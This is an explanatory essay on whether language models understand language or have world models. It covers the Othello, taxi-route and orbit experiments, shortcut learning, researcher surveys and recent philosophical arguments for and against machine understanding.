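The Othello results depended partly on checking whether a model's moves were legal, a test that can be far too easy. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the column still has room.

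"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different situations, the model can identify which continuations are legal after one but not the other.

The tests used three models trained on routes between Manhattan intersections, with each route written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest under varying traffic conditions, and the third on 91 million random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. For every model, a probe could recover the current intersection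 in more than 90% of cases.

On compression, where a true map scores 1, the models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The random-walk model did almost perfectly on distinction, but the other two did poorly. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

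When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. The model trained on 20 million random games did well on their tests, but one that Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games did badly. Random play explores situations that purposeful play avoids. People's writing is more like the championship games, so the success of the best-known Othello model may not carry over to language. Large language models available in 2024 also had mixed results. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often gave different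 answers about what could follow from two equivalent sets of clues.

The verdict on the random-walk taxi model has since changed, as later experiments showed that it had a good map and used it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of the intersections they tested from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also replaced the activations for the taxi's current intersection with those for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted activations for a random intersection.

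Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's errors to confusion between intersections. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation, and on unusually long or strange routes, the signal for the current position weakens until another intersection's signal can override it. The taxi then makes an illegal turn that would be legal at the other intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9% and the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports their explanation, although many failures remained.

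The shortest-route model did much worse on the same test, with only 12.7% of intersections reaching the 90% standard, so Vafa and colleagues' criticism still applies to it. This model found excellent routes despite having a poor map, while the other had a good map but produced a nonsensical one. A model's answers, whether good or bad, are therefore not enough to tell whether it has learned the structure of its world.

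### Orbits without Newton

A model might also learn enough structure for its own task but be unable to use it for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's laws, which generated the data.

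They trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. It found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some did not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the planets' true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

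The 2025 study found a similar weakness in Othello. Models given extra training to report the whole board often got it wrong, but the boards they reported still implied the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to have learned the distinctions that mattered for predicting the next move and neglected others. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models rely on task-specific rules of thumb that fail to transfer to new tasks.

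*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to the format of its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave a similar model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When the model was given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the gravitational force less precisely (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, probes recovered the force (about 0.999) more precisely than the ellipse's dimensions.

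A general-purpose network can learn something close to Newton's account of gravity from positions alone, although Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether the model used the force it represented. Their model that saw more past positions at once learned instead that orbits are ellipses, a description that is also correct and that the astronomer Johannes Kepler identified before Newton explained it. This model predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one. Training that rewards only prediction would therefore favour the ellipse, even though the law of gravity explains far more.

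## How researchers' positions moved after ChatGPT

Mitchell and Krakauer posted their essay in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and published it in *PNAS* in 2023. In their view, people understand things through concepts, which are internal mental models of objects, situations, events and oneself. These models are compact, need little data and represent cause and effect, so people can use them to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate human understanding with astronomers' move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity.

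"The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models" describes two camps. One held that large models already understood language, though not yet as well as people, and that making them bigger would close the gap. The other replied that models had learned the form of language without any experience of what it describes. A model can use the word "tickle", for example, but has never felt one. These sceptics attributed their opponents' view to the Eliza effect, the tendency to see understanding in any machine that talks a little like a person, named after a very simple 1960s chatbot that fooled its users.

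High test scores couldn't settle whether models understand language, because a model can get them for the wrong reasons. One test presented an argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since nobody who stole a car at 17 should lose full citizenship for life. The options were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Google's BERT scored nearly as well as people. Then researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer, and when they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by using accidental patterns in a test's data instead of the ability the test is meant to measure.

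Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models can use much subtler cues, so they might score near-perfectly on any test without humanlike understanding. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a reply to a headline in *Nature*, Mitchell later made the related objection that the headline's claim rested on particular benchmarks. This is a good reason to distrust any single score, but if it applied to every possible test, no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding. BERT's shortcut stopped working when researchers changed the test. A regularity that kept working however they changed the test would be hard to tell apart from knowledge, and Mitchell and Krakauer themselves ask whether "spurious" would still be the right word for it.

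Mitchell and Krakauer leave three possibilities open. Language models may not be the kind of thing that can understand, which would make talk of their understanding a category error. Models may form something like human concepts, which the Othello and orbit experiments later looked for with mixed results. Or models may lack such concepts but still be able to use enormous numbers of statistical correlations to do whatever understanding allows people to do. They suggest that this could count as a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. It would suit problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding would remain better where knowledge is limited and causes matter.

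### What changed inside the field

Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for an oral history of these years. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University calls the quarrel that began in 2020 the "understanding wars". Bender recalls that she and Koller wrote the octopus paper to end a series of arguments on Twitter, but says it didn't. People were also divided over the stochastic parrots paper, and several who were students at the time felt they had to choose a side.

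Some researchers were shocked before ChatGPT, by GPT-3. In 2020, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave GPT-3 logic questions meant to expose it as "a party trick". After several attempts, he had to admit to colleagues that it was much more than that. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania realised that GPT-3 might make it possible to redo a student's five years of work in a month.

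ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 affected nearly everyone in NLP. Iz Beltagy, then at the Allen Institute for AI, says that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a large NLP conference the following week, someone asked whether it would be the last. The company Hugging Face dismissed part of its research team and told Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, that those who stayed would build language models or train them to follow instructions. Julian Michael, who had led the 2022 survey, moved to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended.

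These changes in what people worked on don't show that their beliefs changed. A researcher might switch to language models for the results and the jobs and still think the models understood nothing. Pavlick studied the models because she saw no way to understand language without explaining what they do. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen wasn't worried about the field, because "I don't think we've actually solved the problem." Bender calls chatbots "synthetic text-extruding machines" and considers the field's turn towards them a dead end.

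The debate also became more difficult. In late 2023, Yejin Choi showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly with three- and four-digit numbers. Some people reacted, in her words, "almost as if I'd hurt their baby". Tal Linzen of New York University, who also works for Google, says that some participants in what looks like a scientific conversation have a stake in a very valuable company.

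In July 2026, Phil Resnik told the ACL's annual meeting that the field was suffering from a "success catastrophe". According to Language Log's summary, *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026), he argued that work treating language as a way of getting information into and out of AI systems had overwhelmed the study of language itself. If so, a different result from an exact repeat of the 2022 question would be hard to interpret, because researchers could have changed their minds or different people could have joined the field.

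### A later survey of researchers

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked a related question, whether current systems based on language models are intelligent. They surveyed researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the 303 who gave complete answers, only 29% agreed that these systems were intelligent.

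The two surveys used different statements, so this result doesn't show a fall from 51%. The 2022 statement was about whether some text-only model could understand language, while the later one was about whether existing systems are intelligent. A person could consistently agree with the first and disagree with the second. The later statement also used the word "intelligent" instead of "understand", many of the systems in use by then had learned from more than text, and the respondents came from a wider range of fields. They were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology, a question closer to the one from 2022.

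Researchers chose from ten possible criteria for intelligence, most often generalisation (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%). Between 54% and 59% said current systems lacked each of these. Only 23% thought intelligence required being situated in a physical environment, although 53% said current systems lacked this. So most of the researchers didn't doubt the systems' intelligence simply because the systems had no bodies. The 16% who saw building intelligent systems as a research goal were more likely to think such systems already existed. That could be because they knew the systems better or because they hoped for success, and the survey results don't show which.

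### Models that learn from more than text

The systems under debate have since changed. Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful ones now process images, audio or video as well as text. Developers also train them on human feedback. Raters score outputs by how well they match the behaviour the developers want, and further training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. "Reasoning" models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often reward them for outcomes a computer can check, such as a correct solution to an equation or a program that passes its tests.

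Such a system isn't text-only, so the 2022 statement doesn't cover it and its successes can't show that text is enough. The octopus argument mostly doesn't apply to it either, because images, human ratings and automatic checks resemble the photographs, labels and unit tests that Bender and Koller had already exempted. A sceptic can accept that a leading 2026 model has learned some meaning and still hold to the 2020 argument. But many sceptics would not accept this, since about two-thirds of those who said no in 2022 seem to have ruled out understanding in multimodal models too.

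Agents, which are models that can use software and see the results, are even less like the octopus. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete". But they note that the feedback mostly arrives as more text, that it changes the model itself only if developers use it for further training, and that nothing that happens can hurt the model. They know of no experiment on whether acting in this way changes a model's internal concepts.

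Evidence about what models can learn from text alone has to come from models trained only on text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two studies of such models that fit Michael's story of the octopus coming ashore. In one, colour words were related to one another inside the models in the same way that colours are related in human perception. In the other, researchers showed GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" or "north", in a small grid written out as text. GPT-3 then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but failed when they scrambled which words went with which directions. This suggests that it had already learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to apply them to the grid.

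### How brittle models still are

Other results in the textbook suggest a shallower kind of learning. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. For instance, a model may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not name the celebrity when given the parent. Models can make the inference when both facts are in the prompt, so the weakness lies in how training stores facts rather than in understanding that the relation works both ways. GPT-4 deciphered a simple code 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was unlikely. Later reasoning models did much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affected them. Some models could also define an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then fail to write one, which we wouldn't expect of a person.

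By late 2026, the best models rarely failed on easy questions, but failures had not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. Each group is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are harder for models than a random selection of easy ones would be. Even so, the best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

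Random errors alone would account for part of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The 86% matters to anyone relying on a model, but it doesn't show that correct answers came from shortcuts. BERT's fall to chance accuracy was much stronger evidence of shortcuts.

The remaining errors were also mostly not about language. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less on visual questions than on text. One question asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, and another asked for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, revealed similar weaknesses. In 2022, researchers were more willing to attribute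 understanding to a model with access to images, yet leading models now make most of their elementary mistakes on images. Still, someone who misreads a neon sign may understand English, so these errors are stronger evidence about models' vision than about their understanding of language.

### The positions in 2025 and 2026

The boldest case for current models appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their reasoning and collects replies from philosophers. People judge one another's understanding by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. They reject the objection that language models lack world models, because they think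 having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. The taxi model trained on shortest routes would fail even this requirement, because a few forced detours were enough to throw it off course.

In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. A large enough table could list a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When people judge each other, they also know they are dealing with a human brain, not a table. Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't define intelligence, but his example gives no reason to think that a real language model works like a table. Whether it does depends on what happens inside it, and researchers have found that at least some models compute intermediate steps and keep track of a situation.

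Vannacci replied in *Nature* (*AI and the human mind*, 2026) that such evidence isn't needed, arguing that engineers built these systems to predict words, so prediction already explains their behaviour and there is no reason to add understanding. Keller and Eisenmann think that arguments of this kind misunderstand optimisation. They argue that knowing what a network was trained to do doesn't show how it does it, and that predicting words well may require working out what the words describe. Their answer seems stronger, because Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict the next item in a sequence, and no one could have told from that alone that it kept track of the board.

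Other sceptics base their arguments on what models lack rather than on how developers train them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such views. Yildirim and Paul accept that models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that produce useful predictions, but say they lack the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. Goddu and colleagues deny that models know anything in the human sense. Van Rooij and Guest call language models "decoys" because their success at particular tasks may lead psychologists to mistake them for models of the human mind.

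*The Mimicry Trap*, by Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, challenges sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds. They have to name a test that someone could run, and passing it would have to count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal too. Gilestro accepts that doubts about grounding or agency can be legitimate, but argues that "real understanding" must make some difference that one could observe or use in an explanation. Bender and Koller's definition partly escapes this criticism, because requiring a communicative intent is a claim about what meaning is, not a prediction of what models will fail to do. But that also means a model's performance can't refute or support the definition. Gilestro makes the strongest claims about systems with tools, memory and feedback, and very few about models that have had only the initial training on text,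 which are the closest to what the 2022 survey asked about.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position, treating both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as mistakes. It credits models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, but not with experiential understanding, which it links to having a body, learning continuously and keeping a stable internal state. This resembles Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion that there may be several kinds of understanding.

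Others object to the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds faults in Chen and colleagues' argument but a bigger problem in their question, and criticises their slide from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted at Daily Nous that Alan Turing's 1950 paper, Chen and colleagues' starting point, asks whether machines can think and barely mentions intelligence after its title. Van Duijn and colleagues consider the philosophical disagreement about understanding "partly a dispute about words", but think experiments can still establish how robust the concepts that models learn from text are, and whether acting in the world improves them.
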